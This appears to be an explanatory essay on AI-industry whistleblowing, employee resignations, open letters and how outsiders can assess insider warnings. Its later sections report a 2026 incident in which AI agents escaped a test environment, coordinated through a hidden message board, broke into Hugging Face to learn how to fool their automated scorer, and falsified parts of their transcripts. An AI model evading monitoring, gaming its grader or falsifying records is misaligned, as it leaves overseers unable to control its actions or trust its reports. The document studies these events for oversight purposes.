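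The Directive offers less protection to people who report a danger that breaks no law, because it covers only reports of breaches. These include potential breaches, even when the meaning of the law is uncertain. An engineer in Dublin could argue that an insecure test environment breached the AI Act, which requires makers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks and keep those models secure. The engineer could report this to the company, a national authority or the AI Office. The argument would be harder to make about an unreleased model, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

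### Should a "substantial and specific danger" be enough?

Whether to protect the engineer in every state depends largely on this phrase. Sayidali and colleagues argue for it because many of the worst AI risks are not yet illegal, and they think an employee should not have to identify a broken law before warning the government. The phrase has protected federal employees for decades. Courts have considered how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be, and have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe.

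An engineer can address those three questions with the evidence they have. They might show that the model escaped from a similar environment in two of ten trials, that the next test is on Monday, and that the environment is connected to the internet. California also requires them to estimate casualties or property damage, which is mostly guesswork because it depends on what the model does after it escapes. The word "specific" excludes a general belief that AI is moving too fast.

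Companies reasonably worry about their trade secrets, since a report on the test environment might reveal how they train their models. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields people who disclose a secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only when they do so to report a suspected breach of the law. It doesn't cover the engineer, who suspects a danger but not a breach, so Congress would need to extend that immunity along with the whistleblower protection. Keeping reports confidential can address much of the companies' concern. California's *SB 53* exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law, so a competitor can't get them through a records request.

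Security is harder to protect than trade secrets. A description of how a model could escape might help an attacker, and a government office can leak it or suffer a break-in. LawAI found that SB 53 sets no confidentiality requirements for reporting channels outside the company, which is bad for both the employee and the company. A legislature could name one agency with technical staff and secure systems, and protect employees who take sensitive details there. That would be safer than leaving each employee to choose among dozens of federal authorities.

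A lower threshold would also bring more mistaken reports. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an agency received 1,000 false alarms and spent $50,000 checking each one. The total would be $50 million, a twentieth of the smallest property loss that California treats as catastrophic, so the checking would pay for itself if it prevented one such accident. This leaves out the company's own staff time. But protecting a report only prevents the company from punishing the person who made it. The launch can still go ahead, so a mistaken report does much less harm than it would if every employee could halt the tests.

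An employee who expects to lose their job for poor work might also make a report to gain protection. SB 53 increases this risk by requiring a company to have strong evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Companies can reduce the risk by recording problems with an employee's work when they happen. They can still discipline people for conduct unrelated to a report, even while a court's temporary order is in force.

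The broader standard is better for reports to government, if the agency receiving them can keep secrets and understand the evidence. The case for applying it to reports to the press is weaker, since nobody can withdraw a published description of a security flaw. The EU's limited exceptions are a sensible model for press disclosures. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch argue that California could make up for some of its law's faults by interpreting it generously. The attorney general could start by publishing examples of covered jobs and qualifying dangers, so that the engineer could check before reporting.

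## Is it more effective to stay, to resign or to organise?

An employee whose objection has failed can keep arguing inside the company, resign, or find colleagues who will join the objection. Employees of AI companies tried all three in 2026. They seem to have had the most effect when one person resigned and colleagues who were still at the company backed him publicly.

### Hirschman's theory of exit and voice

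In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked what people do when an organisation they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Economists had mostly studied exit, because a firm that loses customers has to improve or close. But on Nigeria's state railways, Hirschman had seen the customers who cared most about the service switch to lorries when it was bad. The railways lost the people most likely to complain and could survive without their money, so they had little reason to improve.

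Employees of AI companies, too, may be less likely to voice objections when they can easily leave. A safety researcher who could start a similar job at a competitor next month has less reason to argue with a manager. The researchers who care most about safety may also be the first to leave.

Loyal employees stay longer than their own interests would suggest, hoping that the company will improve or that they can improve it, and this gives their objections time to have an effect. But managers can safely ignore a complaint from someone they know will never leave, so an objection is strongest when the employee would rather stay but could believably leave. In November 2023, Microsoft's offer of jobs made it believable that OpenAI's staff would leave. The same threat is much less believable from a researcher with no other offer and a lot of unvested shares.

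Hirschman also wrote about people who stay too long, such as American officials who disliked the Vietnam War but remained in Lyndon Johnson's government. Each could tell himself that the policy would be even worse without him. That argument gets more persuasive as the organisation gets more dangerous, so an official who relies on it may never find the right moment to resign. Meanwhile, his superiors learn to predict his objections, and having him in the room lets them feel that they have considered the other side.

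Leaving an organisation doesn't always get a person away from the harm it causes. A customer who changes brands avoids the bad one, but a serious AI accident could hurt a researcher who had already resigned. Hirschman thought that in cases like this, exit means resigning in protest and fighting the organisation from outside.

### Who is left after a resignation

Suppose that 20 of a company's 100 employees are worried about safety and 10 of them resign. That leaves 10 worried employees out of 90, so their share falls from 20 per cent to 11 per cent. The resignations have made the company less cautious on average, although nobody who stayed has changed their mind. The table extends this example.

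| What happens | Worried employees | All employees | Worried share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone leaves | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Ten worried employees resign | 10 | 90 | 11% |
| The company replaces them, and two of the ten recruits are worried | 12 | 100 | 12% |
| The company replaces them, and none of the recruits is worried | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Nobody replaces them, but they persuade eight colleagues who stayed | 18 | 90 | 20% |

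As the last row shows, a public resignation would make up for the loss only if the ten persuaded eight of the 80 colleagues who had not been worried, or one in ten. That seems possible if they explain their reasons well, but unlikely if they leave quietly.

The effect of resignations at a real company depends on who leaves as well as how many. By Daniel Kokotajlo's count, resignations roughly halved the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of future AGI. Percentages understate the loss of a specialist who knows where the tests are weak, because such a person is hard to replace.

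The main reply is that a resignation can win allies outside the company, such as journalists, legislators and customers, who may put more pressure on executives than ten employees could. Publicity also changes who applies for jobs. A company that loses its reputation for safety may have to pay more for good researchers, which gives it a reason to reform. But if only the worried applicants stay away, the company ends up with recruits like those in the fourth row. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

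### Two resignations in February 2026

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI publicly quit within a week of each other in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team, wrote that "the world is in peril". According to Gizmodo, he also wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself and within the organisation. Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI, objected in the New York Times to the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT.

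Sharma's letter reached about 1 million views in two days, and some readers mocked it. PC Gamer quoted one who called the AI safety resignation letter "a distinct literary genre". Sharma had described pressure to set values aside but did not tie it to a particular decision, so legislators had little to investigate and Anthropic had little to correct. Hitzig's objection was easier to act on, but it concerned a business model that many other internet companies already used.

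### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, he said, understood the stakes but were in a race because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. He also wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives played down their fears in the press. He suggested that the solution might include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

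The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. His resignation was therefore a warning about where the companies were heading.

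He left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares made it harder to accuse him of promoting the company, although he had less to lose than a colleague with years of vested pay.

The response was far larger than in February. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's 2024 thread about leaving OpenAI had reached 6.1 million views.

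### The colleagues who agreed with him

Three researchers still at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing models, posted in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. Both statements appear in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). The third researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

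In *I Agree With Jacob*, the software blogger paddo (2026) argues that these endorsements made the thread go viral. That is plausible, because Coxon alone was easy to dismiss as a recent recruit who had not worked on alignment, whereas Hubinger and Marks were specialists who still had jobs to lose. In Hirschman's terms, Coxon's exit gave his colleagues an occasion to use their voice, which made his exit harder to ignore.

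Lichtenberg offers other explanations. Public opinion had turned against data centres since the spring, and 64 per cent of respondents in a recent poll did not think it was good to build them rapidly. A post can also spread mainly because it is already spreading. In addition, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, which gave readers a recent example of models getting out of control. One case is not enough to separate the effects of these causes, but an employee planning to resign can influence only one of them, colleagues' confirmation of the account, by asking them beforehand whether they would give it.

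Anthropic responded that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to paddo, and OpenAI declined to comment. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not told the public what to do about the danger. Coxon's proposed ban partly answers this complaint, but only governments and companies could carry it out.

### The response in Congress

Dozens of members of Congress called for action within three days. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) lists several of their proposals. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

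House Speaker Mike Johnson gave no sign of planning a broad AI bill, and the House had only four more days in session before the November elections. A senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damage a person's credibility.

The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with getting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate to support the same bill. But Lau and colleagues report that by the end of the month, Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills and President Trump had called the warnings a "hoax".

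Coxon does not appear to have testified to Congress. The Straits Times reported in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) that he was due to appear before New York City Council on 5 October, alongside representatives of large AI companies. The council was considering a package of AI safeguards, and its speaker, Julie Menin, had asked AI whistleblowers to give evidence. A city council has much less power over AI companies than Congress does, but it was ready to hear him within a month.

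### Did Coxon cause the chief executives' calls for a slowdown?

Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman agreed the same day, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

Both companies had been moving in this direction for months before Coxon resigned. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause development on 4 June. On 29 July, Altman said he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. OpenAI had already paused some training after the Hugging Face breach. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, also before the resignation, the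 lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to pace development together.

Amodei had earlier held that the world needed a way to slow down if necessary. In a September essay, he wrote that companies "must slow the pace". Coxon's resignation may have contributed to this change, but so may the growing list of incidents, including a fourth at Anthropic that the company disclosed the day after Coxon left. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, judged that the essay was not necessarily a direct response to Coxon. Amodei's critics suspected a commercial motive. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic, and Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’*, reported that Senator Bernie Moreno had criticised his "alarmist approach" ahead of the company's share listing.

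Coxon probably affected the timing of the calls and the size of their audience more than their content. Amodei would have struggled to work out a detailed proposal from scratch in four days, and he would probably have published something similar that autumn anyway. But Altman answered within hours while the public was paying attention, and he might have taken longer in a quieter week.

The essay also gave Coxon only part of what he wanted. He had suggested a temporary ban on improving capabilities, but Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Paddo's conclusion that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing" is too harsh, because Amodei also promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman matched the promise. Even so, Coxon called the essay "a substantial step" towards the slowdown he had asked for, in ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee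 sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026).

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Six weeks before he resigned, Coxon tried collective action by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the open letter that employees of several AI companies published on 28 July. Hubinger and Leike also signed it. Its only request is that the US government back international work on technical tools and rules that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

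The signatories argued that AI companies might soon automate their own research, that progress could then become too fast for people to control, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories. Of these, 867 gave their names and 267 were anonymous. Anthropic had the most, with 533, followed by OpenAI with 330, Google with 191 and Meta with 62. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

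Those totals are still a small part of the workforce. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an estimate from the first evening that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its DeepMind lab. The percentages are rough because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn. Anthropic's higher share than OpenAI's fits the selection effect, because worried researchers such as Leike had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. It could also mean that signing felt safer at Anthropic, where the chief executive's name was near the top of the list.

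The careful wording helped the letter attract senior people, because someone could sign it without believing that AI would cause extinction or that a slowdown was already necessary. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but he too could support having the option to slow down.

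Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, thought the signatories had weakened the letter too much to reach this agreement. He objected to phrases such as "may need", and to an opening sentence about a better future that was "not guaranteed". He argued that the authorities would close a bridge if experts disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or large. His criticism is fair if the letter is supposed to describe the danger. But a stronger letter with 100 names would probably have been less useful for finding out how many colleagues would support some kind of action.

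That information matters because worried employees often don't know how many others agree with them. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. An employee who sees hundreds of colleagues' names on a list has less reason to think speaking up would make them an outcast.

The letter is weaker evidence that employees can make their own company do something it opposes. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the result. The signatories were also asking the government to act, so their employers had nothing to refuse. Other letters challenged employers more directly. The 13 signatories of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter criticised the companies' own contracts. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a 2026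 letter on military AI, in which nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged their employers to resist pressure from the Pentagon. Both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon at the time, so the signatories were opposing a deal that their executives might want.

The July signatories got some of what they wanted. Chief executives began to talk about pacing, and on 29 September the leaders of six companies signed an accord with Trump. It committed them to internal controls, oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. These measures are useful, but they are not the international tools for slowing development that the letter asked for.

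The signatories had also made no threat. OpenAI's employees did in November 2023, when they said they would resign together unless Altman returned, and he was back within days. A small group of safety researchers could try something similar by telling executives privately that they will all leave if the company launches a model before finishing its tests. The threat would work only if they meant it and the company needed them. If it failed and they left, the selection effect would be at its worst, because the most determined people would all go at once.

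### The case for staying

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, argued for staying in his 2025 essay *Ten people on the inside*. He imagined a company in a hurry, whose leaders cared little about losing control of their models. He argued that even there, about ten concerned employees could reduce the danger by putting in place safeguards that needed few resources and by gathering evidence of risk. They would depend on their colleagues' goodwill, so they might lose what little influence they had if they criticised the company publicly.

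Hubinger also seems to think that he can do more good at Anthropic than outside it. He believes that AI could well kill everyone and that Anthropic has no adequate plan, but he says it is trying its best. His colleague Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team, wrote in a comment on the July letter that safety teams "have to sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months". If he is right, a team that resigned in protest would leave the next risk to less experienced people or to nobody.

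Outsiders tend to underestimate what employees achieve by staying, because successful private objections, such as Mira Murati's over GPT-4 Turbo, rarely become public. A tester who stays can get a weak safeguard fixed within a week, while a resignation can draw 100 million views without changing the next launch.

But the same reasoning can justify staying almost anywhere. Marks wrote that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. If worried staff at each company believe this about the others, they can all contribute to a race they would like to stop. Coxon said that in recent months his colleagues had talked about the big risks around twice a week. They still went back to work afterwards, as he did until September.

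An employee can check whether staying is effective by listing what the company has changed in the past six months because of their objections. Even a short list may justify staying, since one prevented accident could be worth years of frustration. But if the list is empty and managers have stopped asking for their opinion, the company may have come to expect their objections and ignore them.

Deciding in advance when to resign also helps. An employee might write down in January that they will resign if the company launches a model without the tests its own framework requires, and give a copy to a friend who works elsewhere. If the company launches a model without those tests in June, the friend can ask why the employee is still there.

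## How can outsiders judge a warning from inside?

Employees who warn the public about their company usually know much more than their audience but can show very little of it. The best evidence is in test results, internal messages and descriptions of unreleased models, and publishing it could break a contract or help an attacker. The company can also deny the warning without publishing anything, so a journalist or legislator often has two conflicting accounts and no documents.

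A true warning can look weak to outsiders. In June 2024 Platformer noted that Daniel Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint in the New York Times, about Microsoft's Bing test in India, and that Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggested that the charges seemed thin because employees had signed agreements that stopped them from saying more. Microsoft later confirmed the test.

Both sides also have reasons to distort the truth. A company may want to protect a launch or a stock market listing. It can also gain from sounding alarmed, because calling its model dangerous tells customers that the model is powerful. An employee may have a grievance, a job at a competitor or a resignation to justify. Such motives are a good reason to check a claim, but they don't make it false. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, called the leading AI companies "lousy messengers"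 on safety but thought it would be foolish to ignore them.

### Faults, procedures and forecasts

How far an outsider can check a warning depends on what it claims.

| Kind of warning | Example | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific fault | "Models can reach the internet from this test environment" | Records of it happening, or a repeat of the test | Capable testers with full access try repeatedly and fail |
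| A broken procedure | "The company launched before the safety committee's review" | A launch date earlier than the review | A review of that model, dated before the launch |
| A general forecast of catastrophe | "AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade" | Only the catastrophe itself, though accurate short-term predictions would support it | Almost nothing quickly, though repeated failures of short-term predictions would weaken it |

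Claims about procedure are the easiest for outsiders to settle, because checking them takes dates and documents rather than technical skill. Such a claim can be true even when the product is harmless, as in the Bing test. Checking a claim about a fault requires more access, and the evidence can disappear if the company repairs the fault first. An investigator therefore has to test the version that the employee saw.

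Waiting hardly helps outsiders judge a forecast of catastrophe. Suppose one researcher gives a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within ten years, another gives 1 per cent, and the ten years pass safely. The first researcher thought that outcome 90 per cent likely and the second 99 per cent, so it only slightly favours the second forecast. Outsiders can learn more by asking both researchers what they expect to see next year.

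The same person often makes several kinds of claim. In 2024 Kokotajlo put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent, according to an NZ Herald profile that also described the Bing test. Microsoft's confirmation of his account of that test showed that he was well informed about OpenAI's reviews, but it is little evidence for the 70 per cent estimate. Finding that estimate absurd is also little reason to reject what he said about Bing.

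### What complaints and silence are worth

An outsider also needs to know how freely employees can speak. Suppose companies make 2,000 launches and 200 of them, or 10 per cent, have a serious safety problem. The table compares what happens if employees can complain safely with what happens if their companies punish them for complaining. All the figures are invented.

| | Employees can speak safely | Companies punish employees who speak |
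|---|---|---|
| Chance of a complaint if there is a problem | 60% | 15% |
| Chance of a complaint if there is no problem | 5% | 0.5% |
| Launches with a problem and a complaint | 120 | 30 |
| Launches with a complaint but no problem | 90 | 9 |
| Chance of a problem, given a complaint | 120 of 210, or 57% | 30 of 39, or 77% |
| Chance of a problem, given silence | 80 of 1,790, or 4.5% | 170 of 1,961, or 8.7% |

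A complaint is more convincing when making one is dangerous, because in this example fear deters most of the employees with weak evidence. But fear also makes silence less reassuring. Where people can speak safely, silence lowers the estimated chance of a problem from 10 per cent to 4.5 per cent, since most real problems would have led to a complaint. Where companies punish people who complain, silence lowers it only to 8.7 per cent. A company that frightens its staff can't reassure the public much by pointing out that nobody has complained.

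The result for complaints depends heavily on whom fear deters. In the example, fear cuts justified complaints to a quarter and mistaken ones to a tenth. If it cut both to a quarter, a complaint would imply a 57 per cent chance of a problem in both kinds of company. If it cut justified complaints to a quarter but only halved mistaken ones, perhaps because careful people frighten more easily than reckless ones, the figure in the punishing companies would fall to 40 per cent. Silence would still leave a chance of just under 9 per cent in both variations, so the conclusion about silence depends less on whom fear deters.

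The result also depends on how common serious problems are. If only 1 per cent of launches had one, a complaint would raise the chance of a serious problem to 11 per cent where staff could speak safely and to 23 per cent where they could not. Nobody has measured any of these rates at AI companies.

Two complaints are much stronger than one only if they rest on separate evidence. Where employees can speak safely, one complaint would put the chance of a problem at 57 per cent, and a second, independent complaint would raise it to 94 per cent. If the second person only repeats a colleague's story, the chance stays at 57 per cent. Ilya Sutskever largely repeated Mira Murati's story in his memo about Sam Altman.

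Accusers may also base their decision to speak on what they expect others to do. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a person in power who might abuse several others. When the punishment for abuse is severe, each victim has more reason to report if others do, and their reports can become almost uninformative. The analysis fits complaints about a bullying manager better than complaints about a faulty AI model, because several testers can examine the AI model for themselves.

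### How to act on a complaint without exposing its source

The example treats the complaint rates as fixed, but they also depend on what the recipient does with a complaint. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this with three parties, which in an AI company could be a regulator, an executive who may be misbehaving, and an engineer who knows whether the executive is. The engineer can report to the regulator but can't prove anything, and the executive can threaten to retaliate if the regulator intervenes.

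If a regulator inspects a company only after a complaint, an executive can infer from any inspection that somebody complained. The executive can then deter an engineer from complaining by threatening retaliation, and will rarely have to carry out the threat. A regulator that responds too readily to complaints therefore stops receiving them. To keep receiving them, it has to make inspections weaker evidence of a complaint by sometimes inspecting without one and sometimes not inspecting after one.

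An earlier version of the paper, *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (2014), therefore recommends first getting people to complain, then increasing enforcement without making an intervention any more revealing. For example, a regulator could begin by inspecting 20 per cent of the launches that drew a complaint and 4 per cent of the others. Once employees trusted the system, it could raise the rates to 100 per cent and 20 per cent. A complaint makes an inspection five times as likely in both stages, so an executive who sees an inspector learns no more than before about whether anyone complained. At the punishing companies' complaint rates, only about 9 per cent of inspections would follow a complaint.

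The drawback is that the regulator at first leaves most complaints uninspected, which would be reckless if one of them described an imminent danger. Also, in the model, nobody can verify a report, but a fault in an AI system often leaves records. A regulator could reasonably act at once on urgent reports and use the slower method for the rest. In a small team, the inspector's questions might still reveal which engineer complained, so the inspector should also ask about matters that nobody has complained about.

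### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment during a hacking evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. Outsiders can compare OpenAI's account of the incident with an independent review, employees' earlier warnings and a state's lawsuit.

Hugging Face reported an attack, and five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role in it. OpenAI said the models had been trying to obtain the answers to their test. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, was among those who soon called for "far more details" (Fortune, 2026).

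OpenAI's technical report of 26 August showed that staff had seen parts of the problem well before the attack on Hugging Face. In May, an internal team noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents in a hacking evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the company did not need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and OpenAI shut it down. The evaluations resumed two days later, and the main attack took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

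According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the company did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. The staff on call in June misjudged the danger despite having far better access than any outsider, so an insider's sincere reassurance can be as mistaken as an insider's warning.

### What METR found

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them used an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

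METR also corrected the usual explanation of the attack on Hugging Face. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, and they attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. They expected the scorer to check how they had got each answer, but as METR understood it, OpenAI had never implemented that check. Outsiders could hardly have worked this out from OpenAI's first announcement.

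The review provides much less information about how OpenAI's managers behaved. OpenAI set the review's scope, which began on 26 June and excluded the events of May, the later break-in to OpenAI's systems, and the quality of the company's investigation. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. METR said the company had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

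METR disclosed two further weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that it had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. It also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and said this had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, although it stood by its conclusions. The records were also imperfect, since agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated.

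### Had anyone warned OpenAI?

Months before the breach, two employees emailed OpenAI's executives to warn of a specific fault, poor monitoring. OpenAI's later account largely confirmed it. The executives could have checked the warning at the time by listing the current tests and marking which were monitored. The public learned of the emails, and of the executives' reply that testing had to keep to schedule, only when The New York Times reported them in late September.

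There may have been a separate warning about how OpenAI trained its models. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that, after earlier tests in which models escaped their environments, the company heard its training approach could lead to a hacking incident. OpenAI's technical report is consistent with this. Sabin (2026) explains in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the company found training had sometimes rewarded models for getting results by unintended methods.

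Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that public tests and expert assessments had already suggested frontier models could carry out such an attack. But outsiders could not tell from those sources whether OpenAI was monitoring its own experiments. Only insiders knew that, so the two employees' emails were more valuable than another general warning about hacking.

### California's complaint

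On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit company under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. No court has yet tested the allegations in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Bonta makes them "based on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that he believes them but may not have direct proof.

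Bonta blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaping agents, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

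OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with it, had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working constructively with the attorney general. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes no response from him to the figure of 80.

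Some of these allegations are much easier to check than others. A court can check whether OpenAI broke its own policies by comparing them with its records. The count of more than 80 should also be easy to verify, since it supposedly came from the company, but its meaning depends on what counts as losing control. An agent that opens a forbidden web page is a much smaller problem than one that breaks into another company. The gap between 80 and 27 could therefore reflect concealment or a decision to publish only the more serious cases.

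The allegation about culture is the hardest to prove, because people can describe the same decision as reckless or hurried. The June alert supports Bonta's claim that OpenAI missed warning signs, but it doesn't show that the staff on call were thinking about growth. Emails in which executives rejected a safeguard because of the schedule would be better evidence, and the two employees' messages may be evidence of this kind. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted documents. If so, even a state investigator has struggled to get the evidence that outsiders lack.

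Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but this already looks doubtful. OpenAI says in its technical report that it detected suspicious activity itself on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible. Dated messages between the two companies should settle this.

### Warnings that did not come true

Journalists went looking for earlier warnings about OpenAI's monitoring because an accident had happened. They have much less reason to look for emails warning of accidents that never happened. Mistaken warnings are probably common. In the invented example, when employees can speak safely, 90 of the 210 complaints are mistaken. A company that never hears a mistaken warning should worry that its staff are keeping quiet.

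The best-known false alarm came from a company, OpenAI, which withheld the largest version of GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay can't explain why so little damage followed, because the model remained fairly harmless after anyone could download it. OpenAI had overestimated how dangerous this model was, although its worry about machine-written deception made more sense for the more fluent models that came later.

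Claims about procedure can be wrong too. If Murati is right that GPT-4 Turbo went through its safety review, Toner was mistaken when she testified that it had not.

Some warnings look mistaken only because the company listened and fixed the problem. Outsiders can judge a warning more fairly by what was true when the employee gave it, but they need the company's records to do that.

### Independent evaluators

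An evaluator with access to those records can check a claim without asking the public to trust either side. METR did this well for the agents' behaviour, but only after an accident and at OpenAI's invitation. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. With that access, METR could probably have checked the two employees' warning about monitoring in a few days.

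Interviews are particularly useful if they are routine. An engineer who answers an evaluator's question takes less risk than one who approaches a journalist, and if the evaluator interviews the whole team, taking part doesn't mark anyone out as a complainer. But employees must know what they may say. Whatever the reason for it, OpenAI's disputed dismissal of METR's technical contact and two colleagues about a month after the review may make other employees say less to evaluators.

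The evaluator's independence depends on who can end the arrangement. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of the company's models, worth roughly $400,000. Its need for future invitations is a bigger problem. A legal right of access would remove that pressure, and so would a contract that let the evaluator choose its questions and prevented the company from cancelling during an investigation.

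### Confidential reports to regulators

Companies can also report to a regulator on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone has complained. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report on the risks of using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. SB 53 also requires them to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

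These duties cover the period when outsiders know least. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release. A regulator can also receive details that would be dangerous to publish. Delaney and colleagues recommend putting information about defences against malicious insiders in a confidential annex, because malicious insiders could use it as a guide if it were published.

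However, the company writes the report, and the two state laws set no minimum standard for its plan to manage the risks. Delaney and colleagues suggest that reports should include records of misbehaviour by models, cases of cheating on tests, and a description of the monitoring. California could have learned about the agents' messages and unauthorised internet access from such a report at the end of June. But OpenAI says that, even in early July, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand how significant the messages were, so they might have left the messages out. A rule requiring companies to list every unauthorised connection would depend less on what managers consider important.

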